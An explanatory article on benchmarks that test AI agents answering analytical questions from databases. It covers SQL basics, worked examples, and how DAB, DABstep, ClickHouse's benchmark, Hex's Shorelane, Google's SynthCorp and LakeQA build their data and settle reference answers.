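# Benchmarks for AI agents that answer analytical questions from databases

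## What these benchmarks test and how one question is answered

A benchmark for data agents is a fixed set of questions about the data in one or more databases, each with an answer that the benchmark's builders settled in advance. A data agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that answers such questions over several steps by calling tools, mostly database queries and short programs. The benchmark measures how often the agent's final figure or list is correct.

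Companies already use these agents on a large scale. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), reports that Uber's QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million interactive queries a month and that thousands of OpenAI's employees query 70,000 datasets through an internal agent. Many of the questions people ask such systems call for a derived indicator, a figure that no column holds and that must be computed from the records, such as the share of hospital beds in one region or the median waiting time. The agent has to find the right records, combine them correctly and do the arithmetic, and a mistake at any step can produce a wrong number that looks much like a right one.

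### Tables, keys and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. The *Concepts* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row of a table has the same columns, and each column holds one type of data, such as numbers or dates. A row usually stands for one thing or event.

Take an invented health authority with three tables. The table `districts` has one row per district:

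| district | population |
|---|---|
| North | 40,000 |
| South | 10,000 |
| East | 50,000 |

The table `clinics` has one row per clinic:

| clinic_id | district | beds | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | North | 30 | open |
| C2 | North | 10 | open |
| C3 | South | 20 | open |
| C4 | East | 60 | open |
| C5 | East | 40 | closed |

And `inspections` has one row for each clinic's score in a given year:

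| clinic_id | year | score |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2024 | 80 |
| C1 | 2025 | 90 |
| C2 | 2025 | 70 |
| C3 | 2025 | 60 |
| C4 | 2025 | 50 |

The schema describes these tables, their columns and the keys that link them. A primary key identifies each row of a table, so no two rows may share its value and no row may leave it empty, according to *SQL Constraint and Assertion*, a chapter of SQL-99, a guide to the SQL standard. A foreign key is a column whose values must match values in another table. Here `clinic_id` is the primary key of `clinics` and a foreign key in `inspections`, where it cannot identify a row by itself because C1 appears twice. Once a database's designer declares a foreign key, the system enforces it. In an example from the PostgreSQL manual, a table of weather readings refers to a table of cities, and the system rejects a reading for Berkeley because Berkeley is not in the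 cities table.

A query is an instruction to return some data, and SQL is the standard language for writing one. Analytical queries mostly combine filters, joins and aggregates. A filter keeps the rows that meet a condition. For example, `WHERE status = 'open'` keeps four of the five clinics. A join pairs rows from two tables by comparing the values in a chosen column, called the join key. Joining `clinics` to `districts` on the district name puts the population of 40,000 beside both C1 and C2.

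An ordinary join drops any row that has no match in the other table. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* gives the example of a weather reading for Hayward, which is missing from the result because the cities table has no entry for Hayward. Joining `clinics` to `inspections` this way would also drop clinic C5, because it has no score. An outer join keeps such rows and leaves the missing values empty.

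PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* defines an aggregate as a function that computes a single result from multiple input rows. Counts, sums, averages, maxima and minima are aggregates. For example, the sum of `beds` over the open clinics is 120.

### The agent, its harness and the parts of an item

A language model can write a query but cannot run it. The harness, which is the program around the model, gives it tools for this, along with standing instructions and usually a limit on the number of steps. On each turn, the model requests a tool, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn. The loop ends when the model returns an answer or reaches the limit.

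Ma and colleagues built a plain harness of this sort, with four tools, for one of the models they tested. `list_db` returns the names of the tables in a database, `query_db` runs a query, `execute_python` runs a program, and `return_answer` submits the answer and stops the run. Any tool call that takes longer than 600 seconds fails. If a result is longer than 10,000 characters, it is saved to a file and the model receives only a preview. The other models ran inside commercial harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a score on such a benchmark depends on both the model and the harness.

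Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of the field, write a run down formally. The inputs are a task *T*, the initial state of the data *D*₀, an execution environment *E* and a model *M*. The run is then a sequence

(*a*₁, *o*₁, *D*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂, *D*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *D*ₙ), *R*

in which *a*ᵢ is an action such as a query, *o*ᵢ is the observation that comes back, *D*ᵢ is the state of the data afterwards and *R* is the final result. The model chooses each action in the light of all the earlier ones and their results, and this separates an agent from a system that produces its output in one go. DAB's questions only require reading, so the databases stay as they were and the run comes down to actions and observations.

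An item in one of these benchmarks has five parts: the question, the data, the tools, the reference answer and the checker. The reference answer is the one the benchmark treats as correct, and the checker is the program or procedure that compares the agent's answer with it. Benchmarks organize these parts differently. In DAB, each question has its own reference answer and checking script, while questions on the same dataset share the data. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face, also gives each question a label of easy or hard and guidance on the form of the answer, such as the number of decimal places.

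### One question from start to finish

In this example, the item's question is "What share of beds in open clinics is in North?" The data are the three tables above, the tools are the four from DAB's plain harness, and the reference answer is 33.3%. A correct run might go like this.

1. The agent lists the tables and gets back `clinics`, `districts` and `inspections`.

2. It reads the schema. The table `clinics` has columns for district, beds and status, which is everything the question needs. Nothing marks the other two tables as irrelevant, and the agent has to leave them out on the strength of the column names.

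3. It looks at some rows. The first three clinics all have the status `open`, which leaves the spelling of the alternative unknown, so the agent also requests the distinct values of `status` and gets `open` and `closed`. The check is cheap and it matters, because in many systems a filter on `'Open'` with a capital letter would match no rows at all.

4. It runs a query that computes the two sums it needs:

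```sql
SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN district = 'North' THEN beds ELSE 0 END) AS north_beds,
       SUM(beds) AS all_beds
FROM clinics
WHERE status = 'open';
```

The `CASE` expression counts a clinic's beds if the clinic is in North and zero otherwise. The database returns 40 (30 + 10) and 120 (30 + 10 + 20 + 60).

5. It divides 40 by 120 and returns 33.3%.

If the agent had left out the last line of the query, the total would have included the closed clinic's 40 beds, and the answer would have been 40 of 160, or 25%. The database would have raised no error. Zhou and colleagues call a run that ends normally with a wrong result a silent failure, and they count it among the most dangerous failures in data analysis. These benchmarks need a reference answer because checking only whether the code ran would miss such failures.

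Runs on real benchmarks follow the same pattern but are much messier. Egg and colleagues print a full run by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was asked which fees applied to a certain merchant on the tenth day of 2023. The agent listed the seven files available and read the manual. It then wrote code that treated the merchant file as a lookup by name when the file was a list, got an error, and corrected the code on the next step. It opened the fee rules, searched the payments file for a `date` column that did not exist, read the file's documentation, found 37 payments by the merchant on that day and matched them against the rules. After eight steps it returned 32 fee numbers in the form the guidance required. The answer was wrong because the list included too many fees. Some fees depend on a merchant's monthly fraud rate and other monthly statistics, which the agent never computed, although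 at its second step it had loaded the manual that explains them.

The number of steps also varies widely between agents. On DAB's questions, Ma and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged about 13 tool calls per run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code about 30. On the most laborious question, Sonnet averaged 159. Exploration of the kind in steps 1 to 3 above made up 51% of calls for GPT-5.5, 39% for Sonnet and 22% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

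### From one query to many steps

These benchmarks grew out of text-to-SQL, the older task of turning one question into one SQL query. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, a large early test of this task that uses tables from Wikipedia. Each question concerns a single table. For example, one table lists players drafted into the Canadian Football League, and the question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" The system receives the question and the column names, and must produce a query that counts the teams in rows where the college is York. The result is 2. A WikiSQL query picks one column, applies an aggregate if the question needs one, and filters the rows, with no joins.

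*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced questions that call for joins, along with grouping and nested queries, over databases of several tables each. The test databases are separate from the training databases, so a system cannot succeed by memorising one schema. *Spider* leaves out questions that need outside knowledge or a calculation, even one as simple as subtracting a person's year of birth from their year of death to find how long they lived. That rule would probably have excluded the clinic question too, because it requires division.

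In *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) objected that Spider's databases were too small to resemble real ones, with about 2,000 rows each, against 549,000 in their own benchmark, BIRD. BIRD also includes the kind of untidy values found in real databases. In one of its databases, salaries are stored as text with a currency sign and commas, which a query must remove before averaging them. Some questions depend on facts that aren't in the schema, such as a bank's rule that only accounts of type "OWNER" qualify for loans, so BIRD supplies a short note with those facts. The task is still to produce one query, which Li and colleagues write as *Y* = *f*(*Q*, *D*, *K* | *θ*), where *Y* is the query, *Q* the question, *D* the database, *K* the note and *θ* the model's parameters.

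*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses databases from commercial data warehouses and similar sources. They average 744 columns each, compared with 54 in BIRD and 27 in the original Spider. The main version departs from earlier benchmarks by giving an agent a question, a connection to the database and a folder of project code and documents, but no prepared schema. The agent writes and revises code until it has a result. Two companion versions, lite and snow, keep the older format, in which the system receives a schema and documents and returns one query.

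DABstep and DAB have no such companion versions. DABstep's agents use Python to work on files, including a table of more than 138,000 card payments and a manual of fee rules, so the benchmark involves no database system. DAB does use database systems, usually several. Every question needs data from at least two databases, often in systems with different query languages, and DAB's builders deliberately made the data harder to join and read.

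| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Data | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 2017 | 80,654 | 24,241 single tables | one query |
| Spider | 2018 | 10,181 | 200 databases | one query |
| BIRD | 2023 | 12,751 | 95 databases, 33.4 GB | one query |
| Spider 2.0 | 2024 | 632 | 213 databases | text, a table or a changed database (one query in lite and snow) |
| DABstep | 2025 | over 450 | seven files | a number, a short text or a list |
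| DAB | 2026 | 104 | 17 datasets in four database systems | text that contains the answer |

### Four assumptions that agents break

Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, an article from the database company ClickHouse, lists four assumptions behind a decade of text-to-SQL testing. The system receives the schema at the start, it gets one attempt, each question has one reference query (often called gold SQL), and the score depends on whether the system's query returns the same result as the reference. Brown argues that agents at work still have the core task of turning a question into SQL, but that these assumptions no longer hold.

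Giving the model the schema is easy with three clinic tables but awkward with 744 columns, and one of DAB's datasets has 2,754 tables. Newer benchmarks have loosened the assumption that the model is given the schema, rather than dropping it. In DAB's main runs, every agent receives a description of the databases and their tables, plus hints about faults in the data. When Ma and colleagues removed both, the agents made between three and nine more tool calls per run because they had to work out what the description would have provided.

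A system that gets a single attempt has no feedback from running its query, such as a sign that a column name was wrong or that a filter matched nothing. For this reason, Lei and colleagues argue that the lite and snow versions of their benchmark, which look simpler than the main one, are not easier.

Yu and colleagues knew that many questions have several correct queries, and they had their annotators settle on one pattern so that similar questions would get similar labels. A single reference query no longer works for an agent, which could answer the clinic question with the query above, with two separate queries and a division, or by loading all five rows into Python and adding them up there. In DAB, one query would normally not be enough, because the records sit in different systems.

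Without a reference query to run and compare against, the checker has to judge the final answer. Brown's own benchmark treats a result as correct if at least two of three language models reached it independently. DABstep and DAB compare the answer with a figure, name or list that their builders set beforehand.

Like the older tests, both benchmarks assume that every question has a single right answer. Ma and colleagues excluded open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?" and questions that depend on live outside services, because neither kind has a stable answer to check against. Egg and colleagues similarly left out reports and recommendations, which analysts also write, so that a program could mark the answers.

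## How the test databases are built

To fix the correct answers in advance, benchmark builders need data that don't change and that they are free to share. The databases companies use every day usually meet neither requirement. ClickHouse's warehouse holds customers' names and billing figures, so Brown could not release it. A live warehouse also changes constantly, so two models tested on different days would query different data.

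Public data solve these problems, but they are typically clean, while the companies that Ma and colleagues interviewed had records scattered over several systems, with mismatched identifiers and facts buried in free text. Hex, which makes data-analysis software, calls public benchmark data "demo shaped" in *How we built a lab to evaluate data agents*. Models may also have seen the data in training. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, already affects Spider. Brown found that one model could complete Spider's questions almost word for word.

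Builders can get around this in four main ways. They can damage public data until it resembles a company's, rebuild a private warehouse with invented contents, write a fictional company's data by hand, or simulate a company with software.

### Corrupting public data

DAB consists of public data that Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged. They first spent about two months interviewing six companies that were building data agents, in fields from healthcare to food services, and analysing the answers. Four features recurred, and DAB reproduces them: the data sit in several database systems, identifiers for the same entity are formatted differently in different places, some facts appear only in free text, and some questions need knowledge that the data do not contain. All 104 questions need several databases; 76 also involve mismatched identifiers, 87 involve facts in text and 64 need outside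 knowledge.

For most of DAB's 17 datasets, the builders looked for data with several tables that they could later separate and a free-text column in which they could hide facts. For example, `bookreview` began as a public collection of Amazon books and their reviews, in two tables. Four of the datasets come from earlier benchmarks and the others from open data repositories.

They then broke the link between the tables. A book that had the same identifier in both now appears as `bid_123` in the `book_id` column of one table and as `bref_123` in the `purchase_id` column of the other, so an ordinary join on these columns returns no rows.

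They also deleted columns that would give an answer away. Before deleting the publication date, publisher and language, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each book's `details` text to mention each value in a natural sentence, changing as little else as possible. In the clinic database, this would mean deleting the `district` column and giving each clinic a note such as "a 30-bed site serving the northern district". North's share of open beds would still be 33.3%, but a simple filter would no longer be enough to calculate it.

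The builders then put the book details into PostgreSQL and the reviews into SQLite, a lightweight system that keeps a database in a single file. Across DAB, they placed tables roughly where a company would. Day-to-day records went into PostgreSQL, SQLite or MongoDB, large tables for analysis into DuckDB, and long texts into MongoDB, which has its own query language.

The last step is to write the description and the hints that go to the agent. An agent learns from the `bookreview` hints that `book_id` and `purchase_id` refer to the same books and that it can match them despite their different formats. The hints may include a definition when a question needs specialist knowledge.

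The builders altered other datasets more heavily. In `usaspending`, which lists US government contracts, they replaced characters in the award identifiers with look-alikes, such as the letter O for a zero, each with a probability of about 0.1. They did this separately in the two tables that share the identifier. If an identifier has ten replaceable characters, both copies stay intact with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so an exact join would lose most contracts. They also turned contract amounts into free text, so $1.5 million may appear as `1500000`, as `1.5M`, in words, or as the sum `$1,050,000 + $450,000`. For some columns, a coding agent generated thousands of plausible prefixes for the values, such as `FY2023_` and `DOD-`, so that no short rule could strip them all. A few datasets were already messy. In `music_brainz_20k`, for example, an agent has to work out which records refer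 to the same song.

The builders keep the undamaged originals, so they can compute each reference answer from them. But the originals are public, so an agent with network access could download, say, the category labels for the news articles in `agnews`. Ma and colleagues cut off the agents' network access to prevent this, but that does not remove anything a model learned in training.

The damage also has no realistic cause. In *SynthCorp*, a paper from Google, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) object that adding noise to a clean database spoils tables in isolation and leaves none of the memos, views and old copies that real changes produce. DAB's own interviews partly support this. In the one response that Ma and colleagues print, from a maker of project-management software, some tables share an ordinary customer number, but matching customers to sales records requires recognising that "IBM"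 and "International Business Machines" are the same company. Such mismatches come from the way people enter names. Putting a different random tag on every row also tests whether an agent notices a mismatch, but it is hard to imagine a company producing such tags.

### Rebuilding a private warehouse

Brown started from the questions that ClickHouse's employees asked DWAINE, the company's internal analytics assistant, and the structure of the warehouse that DWAINE queries. DWAINE handles about 100 messages on a typical weekday, and its logs record each question along with the SQL, the results and the final answer.

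The rebuilt warehouse has 18 tables and 865 columns in two layers. One layer covers product usage and billing in wide tables with the joins already done, so a typical question needs only a filter and an aggregate on a single table. The other layer, with 746 of the columns, comes from Salesforce, a customer management system. It has a star schema, in which tables of events, such as support cases, refer to tables that describe the things involved, such as accounts. To answer a question there, an agent must match a name to an organization, use a key to find that organization's account, then look up the account's cases or sales. Only the organization identifier connects the two layers.

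The builders kept this structure and replaced the contents. In the questions, they swapped e-mail addresses, account numbers and internal links for values from Faker, a program that generates fake data. Names in running text have no fixed pattern, so the builders used a model to find them, deliberately biased towards flagging too much. They also multiplied the billing figures in each question by a factor chosen for that question, which preserves ratios. For example, $40,000 and $60,000 might become $52,000 and $78,000. A program then scanned every question again and would have stopped the build if it had found any real identifier with a recognisable format.

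An agent can answer the altered questions only if the organizations they name exist in the data, so the builders added each one under the exact identifier used in the question. They also added many invented organizations across twelve cloud regions and ten industries, with eighteen months of daily history that includes drift, noise and spikes in usage. Without these, an agent could find the right organization by listing the few in the database.

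Fixed random seeds make the result repeatable. A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A single command can therefore evaluate each model against an identical warehouse.

The reconstruction covers only part of what employees ask about. Brown had 475 candidates after removing log entries that were not self-contained questions, but the rebuilt schema could answer only 243 of them. Further checks, including the three models' vote on each answer, left 201. These questions are real, but they were selected to fit the 18 tables. The records are invented, so they contain only the irregularities that the builders thought to add. The final scan covers only identifiers with a recognisable format, so privacy depends partly on the model that picked out names. ClickHouse has released its harness but not the questions, answers or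 data.

### Writing a fictional company by hand

Hex's *Introducing DataBench* presents a benchmark set in a fictional company, so there are no real customers whose privacy needs protecting. The company, Shorelane Commerce, sells office supplies and has about $129 million in yearly revenue. It sells directly to consumers, supplies businesses on subscription, and takes a 15–25% cut of other merchants' sales on its marketplace. More than 30,000 handwritten lines of data generators, transformation code, documentation, events and staff descriptions produce six years of data, with millions of rows in dozens of tables.

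Much of that text gives Shorelane a history of data problems. The company moved to a new sales platform in 2021 and lost some customer identifiers in the process. It bought a competitor that year and never finished merging the records. In 2022 it renamed a sales channel without correcting the older rows, and in 2023 it changed its subscription plans but let many customers keep their old ones. Three advertising platforms report different totals for the sales they brought in. Every customer has at least two identifiers, and some have four.

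These faults make short questions hard. One task asks how order volume and booked value are trending in each sales channel, and an agent has to settle four matters that the question does not mention:

- **The date.** Each order has a creation time and a later time at which it reached the warehouse. The gap between them varies around a migration, so the choice moves orders from one month to another.
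- **The orders to count.** Shorelane's documented convention keeps cancelled orders in booked volume.
- **The channel names.** The labels `mobile` and `mobile_app` refer to the same channel, before and after the renaming.
- **The revenue column.** Five columns could each pass for revenue, and finance, marketing and operations staff use different ones.

An agent gets some help from a semantic layer, a maintained set of business definitions for the raw tables. These definitions are sound but incomplete, and for this task the default one does not match what the finance team means by "booked".

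Hex drew on its experience with customers' data to make Shorelane realistic, but its visits to customers remind it that Shorelane is still not messy or confusing enough. It also reports that real customer warehouses are several orders of magnitude larger than demonstration datasets. Hex had to change five tasks it had designed to be impossible, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 kept finding correct ways to solve them using other records. Hex keeps the tasks private so that models do not train on them, but plans to publish the Shorelane environment.

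### Simulating a business over time

Google's SynthCorp generates a company's history and derives the data from it. The output, a data estate, consists of databases, a store of documents such as policies and meeting notes, and a catalog that describes the tables and defines business terms, often incompletely.

Zhang and colleagues use a running example of a coffee shop over 14 days. On Day 3, the shop starts recording which milk goes into each drink. A copy of the sales table from before the change remains in the database as `transactions_v1`. The live table, `transactions`, gains a `milk_choice` column, which is empty for all earlier sales, and a memo announces the new menu. On Day 10, a policy on staff drinks leads to $0 sales and a second memo.

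Suppose the shop sells 100 drinks a day, and a question asks for oat milk's share of drinks since the shop began recording milk. If 300 of the 1,200 drinks sold since then had oat milk, the answer is 25%. An agent that divides by all 1,400 rows gets 21.4%, and one that opens `transactions_v1` finds no milk column.

To set up such a simulation, a user describes the business in a few lines and chooses the kinds of difficulty to include. A language model then proposes event types, which are reusable descriptions of things that happen in the business. Routine event types, such as a day's sales or a weekly audit, fill the tables, and disruptions, such as the menu change, alter them. Each event type comes with parameters such as opening hours, a rule for how often it recurs, a note on what an analyst would need to know, and limits on its timing. The limits are inequalities between start times *s*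 and finish times *f*. For example, the menu change *M* must fall within the period of daily sales *R*:

*s*_R ≤ *s*_M and *f*_M ≤ *f*_R

If the change came before Day 1 or after Day 14, every row would have the same columns and the difficulty would disappear. The user reviews and approves the event types before the simulation continues.

SynthCorp then translates each event type into a program built from twelve primitives, which are small operations with declared inputs and outputs. Five of them call a language model to design a table, write a document, define a probability distribution, generate a value or simulate a conversation between staff. One samples from a distribution. Four insert rows, save the result of a query, alter a table or read documents. The last two repeat an action or delay it. The operation that alters a table copies it first, which is how `transactions_v1` is created.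 Because the language model can change the data only through these operations, the software can check a program before running it. For instance, it rejects any program that makes up values for a foreign key instead of copying them from the table the key refers to.

A scheduler places the events on a virtual calendar. A language model proposes the times, and a solver moves any that break a limit to the nearest permitted time. The events then run in order, and a log records each operation with its time, its inputs and the event that caused it. Agents never see this log. Zhang and colleagues use it to write questions and check the reference answers.

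Users choose from five kinds of difficulty, or complexity dimensions:

| Dimension | What makes the data hard to use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Business glossary | a code or term has its definition outside the schema | status code 4 marks a voided order |
| Implicit business rules | a document contains a rule that the schema does not enforce | a memo excludes staff-discounted sales from revenue |
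| Multi-granularity | detailed rows sit beside coarser summaries | daily register totals beside single sales |
| Table redundancy | old or partial copies sit beside the authoritative table | an audit snapshot stays in the database |
| Schema drift | older rows lack newer columns | `milk_choice` is empty before Day 3 |

Zhang and colleagues generated seven estates. The table counts below include saved reports and views, and the build time is the time taken to translate the event types into programs and run them.

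| Estate | Days simulated | Tables | Rows | Documents | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music store | 60 | 11 | 5,500 | 5 | 22 minutes |
| Banking | 120 | 25 | 22,600 | 7 | 21 minutes |
| Retail-10 | 14 | 33 | 12,700 | 11 | 27 minutes |
| Logistics | 30 | 60 | 14,000 | 26 | 45 minutes |
| Insurance | 120 | 126 | 130,100 | 18 | 64 minutes |
| Retail-100 | 14 | 272 | 30,500 | 104 | 86 minutes |
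| Retail-1000 | 28 | about 1,400 | 1.5 million | about 1,400 | 11.6 hours |

The three retail estates are all coffee businesses, from a single shop to a regional chain that has bought a competitor with incompatible records.

Automatic checks for faults such as broken foreign keys and failed queries found none in the six smaller estates and few in Retail-1000. Subtler faults were more common. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as judge and found that the programs broke 6.2% of the required dependencies between columns or rows in the smaller estates and about 17% in Retail-1000, for example by drawing two related columns independently. Some generated documents also contradict the data. These faults do not make the reference answers wrong, because those come from running a query on the finished database, but a document that misdescribes a column could mislead an agent.

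The banking estate can be compared with real data because it shares its schema with a Czech bank's records in BIRD. Weekends account for 28% of transactions in the simulation and 29% in the real bank, but other measures match less closely. The busiest fifth of accounts make 29% of simulated transactions and 37% of real ones. Account balances add up on only 92% of the simulated account-days that could be checked, compared with all of the real ones. In Retail-1000, at least 82% of each day's receipts from Day 8 onwards carry the time 06:00, so a question about the shops' busiest hour would have a meaningless answer.

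Zhang and colleagues reply that their tasks test whether an agent can find the right tables and rules, so the data values matter much less. This argument is reasonable for a question about which copy of a table to trust, but weaker for derived indicators. Real payments usually include a few very large ones, which pull the mean well above the median. If simulated payments have fewer extremes, the mean and median are closer together, and a tolerant checker might accept an answer that uses the wrong one.

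### Using government data as they are

Some benchmarks use public data unchanged and rely on its scale. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines English Wikipedia with an archive of data.gov, the US government's open-data site, made by Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. Removing duplicate versions of the same resource, such as one table in two formats, left about 40 million files (9.5 terabytes), including reports, web pages and tables with millions of rows.

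A collection like this is a data lake, a store of files with no common schema. An agent has to search for files, download them and work out how they relate. One question requires eight documents, starting with the neighbourhoods around Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, then covering their elementary schools, class sizes and records of violent incidents. The files are naturally untidy because many different agencies published them. But a data lake lacks many of the difficulties of company data, such as departments that define revenue differently or an internal memo that changes how to count a sale. The files are also public, so models may have been trained on many of them.

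### Comparing the approaches

| | Size | Realism | Privacy | Repeatability | Reported building effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | 17 datasets, from 2 to 2,754 tables each | real records, mostly with artificial damage | public data | fixed files | about 50 author-hours per dataset |
| ClickHouse's warehouse | 18 tables, 865 columns | real structure and questions, invented records | identifying details replaced, data unpublished | fixed seeds | none given |
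| Shorelane | dozens of tables, millions of rows | invented, from experience of customers' data | no real customers, tasks withheld | saved states that scripts restore | over 30,000 lines by hand |
| SynthCorp | 11 to about 1,400 tables | invented, partly checked against real data | no real customers | new estates on request | 21 minutes to 11.6 hours of computing |
| LakeQA | about 40 million files | real and largely unaltered | public data | fixed snapshot | nine annotators for 1,007 questions |

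None of the four constructed environments is close in size to the 70,000 datasets that OpenAI's employees query. DAB's highest table count is unusual among its datasets, since 15 of the 17 have six tables or fewer. There is little evidence that the environments are realistic. Only Zhang and colleagues measured how much their invented records differ from real ones. For ClickHouse's warehouse and Shorelane, the only evidence is their builders' own claims.

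All of these approaches can make tests repeatable by giving every model the same data, although Hex found it hard to keep the workspace around Shorelane identical for all its engineers. Benchmark builders also need to replace a database once models have learned it. ClickHouse can draw new questions from its employees' traffic, and SynthCorp can simulate another business within hours. DAB's builders would have to find and damage another public dataset.

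The build times for DAB and SynthCorp are hard to compare directly because they cover different work. DAB's 50 hours per dataset, about 850 hours in all, include writing the questions and checking the answers. SynthCorp's times exclude both, as well as platform development and the user's review of the event types. The two differ most in the time needed to expand each collection. An eighteenth DAB dataset would probably take about as long as the earlier ones, while another small SynthCorp estate would take a short review and less than an hour of computing.

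## How questions and reference answers are written

Once the databases are ready, a benchmark's builders decide what to ask and which answers count as correct. Mistakes at this stage are hard for outsiders to spot. A wrong reference answer penalizes agents that answer correctly and rewards those that make the same error as the builders.

### Where the questions come from

Ma and colleagues began by asking analysts and engineers who build data agents at six companies to list the questions that users put to an agent, or would like to, and to describe how an analyst would answer each one by hand. One company, which makes project-management software, sent dozens of questions, including which deals are "at risk". To answer that one, the analyst would apply the company's own definition, which covers deals due to close within 30 days with a probability below 50%, and customers with billing problems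 or declining usage.

The companies' data were private, so the DAB researchers wrote new questions for public datasets, with two people writing each one. They took other questions from four existing benchmarks and reworded some to remove ambiguity. The interviews therefore shaped the kinds of difficulty in DAB, but the researchers chose what to ask. Some questions are far more exact than anything an employee would type. For example, one asks for the patent categories with the highest exponential moving average of filings, with a smoothing factor of 0.2.

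Brown started with 501 candidates from the logs of ClickHouse's internal assistant and removed them in stages:

| Stage | Questions left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the logs | 501 | |
| Curation | 475 | pasted transcripts, web-page code, long lists of names, and questions that depend on an earlier message |
| Schema check | 243 | questions that the 18 rebuilt tables cannot answer |
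| Vote by three models | 204 | questions on which all three models gave different answers |
| Legal review | 201 | three more questions |

The schema check removed 232 of the 300 discarded questions, and the vote removed another 39. Brown regards those 39 as not reliably answerable, but models also disagree when a question is hard, so the vote probably discarded some questions that would have separated strong agents from weak ones. Curation also favours standalone questions, although on a typical weekday 40 to 70 of the assistant's roughly 100 messages follow an earlier one in the same conversation.

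Even so, the 201 questions are requests that staff made because they needed the answer. Hex looked at what its customers ask and wrote tasks in the same style for its fictional company, such as "What was conversion by device and browser for our campaigns?" It describes real prompts as vague and says users often want a recommendation or a suggestion of where to look next.

SynthCorp, Google's business simulator, needs no one to ask anything. Zhang and colleagues give a language model the note for analysts that comes with each type of event, together with the affected tables and documents, and the model drafts a question and a program to answer it. Other software searches the finished database and the event log for nine patterns that make data hard to use, such as a copy of a table that has stopped updating. The generator keeps a draft only if it passes three checks:

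- The tables, documents or catalog contain visible evidence of the difficulty, since agents cannot see the log.
- The question uses business terms and does not name the tables or columns.
- The program runs and returns a result that is not empty.

SynthCorp also combines simple questions into composite ones. In the coffee shop, an agent might have to find oat milk's share of drinks, excluding free staff drinks. The software removes one condition at a time and checks that the answer changes. Suppose 300 of 1,200 drinks had oat milk and 20 were free. If 10 of the free drinks had oat milk, the correct share is 290 of 1,180, or 24.6%, and an agent that ignores the staff rule gets 25%. If only 5 did, the correct share is 295 of 1,180, which is also 25%, so the software would reject the question because it doesn't test the staff rule.

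Of SynthCorp's 256 questions, 101 are composite. All of them were written to test a difficulty in the simulation, so they are weak evidence of how often such difficulties arise at work. Zhang and colleagues concede that many of the questions are relatively simple for the strongest models.

### How builders settle the right answer

Ma and colleagues computed DAB's reference answers from the original data, before it was damaged. This works only if the damaged data still contain the answer. Suppose the language model that rewrote the clinic notes dropped the district from the note for C2, a clinic in North with 10 beds. An agent could then find at most 30 beds in North out of 120 in total and would answer 25%, but the reference answer would still be 33.3%. Ma and colleagues guard against this by checking the rewritten text themselves.

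Clean data also don't prevent people from misreading a question, so Ma and colleagues added a second check to DAB. Two of them independently solved every question and compared results. When they disagreed on a question, the cause was nearly always ambiguous wording. They then reworded the question and asked another author to solve the new version, repeating this until everyone reached the same answer. This process is slow, and it cannot catch a misunderstanding that the whole team shares. They acknowledge that some questions may still be ambiguous.

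Brown had no clean original to compute reference answers from, because the logs record the assistant's answers but not whether they were right. He instead used the two-out-of-three vote, with models from three companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each working through the warehouse separately. All three agreed on 104 of the 201 final questions (51.7%), and two of the three agreed on the other 97.

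Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, a system for finding faulty benchmark items, set out why agreement is evidence at all. If *K* models are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them are wrong and still agree is at most

(1 − *p*)^*K*

If four models are each right 65% of the time, the limit is 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%. Brown's rule is weaker because it requires only two of three models to agree. At the same accuracy, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³, or about 28%. The risk of accepting a wrong answer is lower than that, because two models must also give the same wrong result, which independent arithmetic errors would seldom produce.

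Models voting on a reference answer can agree on a wrong one, because they often make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose the health authority has a memo saying that official bed figures exclude closed clinics, and an employee asks, "What share of beds is in North?" Three models that don't read the memo will all answer 40 of 160, or 25%. That becomes the reference answer, and an agent that reads the memo and returns 33.3% is marked wrong. Brown acknowledges the problem: "We do not know how often the committee agrees on something wrong." Human-checked answers are a future goal.

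Gemini 2.5 Pro found the Salesforce tables on only 55% of the questions that need them, so the reference answers to many of those questions probably depended on the other two models agreeing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also among the 28 models that Brown ranks, so both helped set the answers used to score them.

SynthCorp can check a reference program against a log of how the data came about. Several language models first write their own queries for a question. If the results differ, one model defends the draft program and others challenge specific clauses, citing events in the log. Another model judges the debate, which runs for up to five rounds. A separate audit then checks that the answer fits the logged history of changes, that the program reads only authoritative tables, that its filters match the rules that generated the data, and that adding rows to an old copy of a table doesn't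 change the answer.

In one case, models used the log to find an error that voting would have confirmed. A question about a simulated coffee shop chain required the number of Bronze loyalty members as of August 21. On August 26, an event in the simulation moved members between tiers and overwrote the old values. The draft program counted members by their current tier and got 880. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in all 12 attempts. Models that could consult the log found the later change and switched to a table of past tiers, which gave the correct figure of 826.

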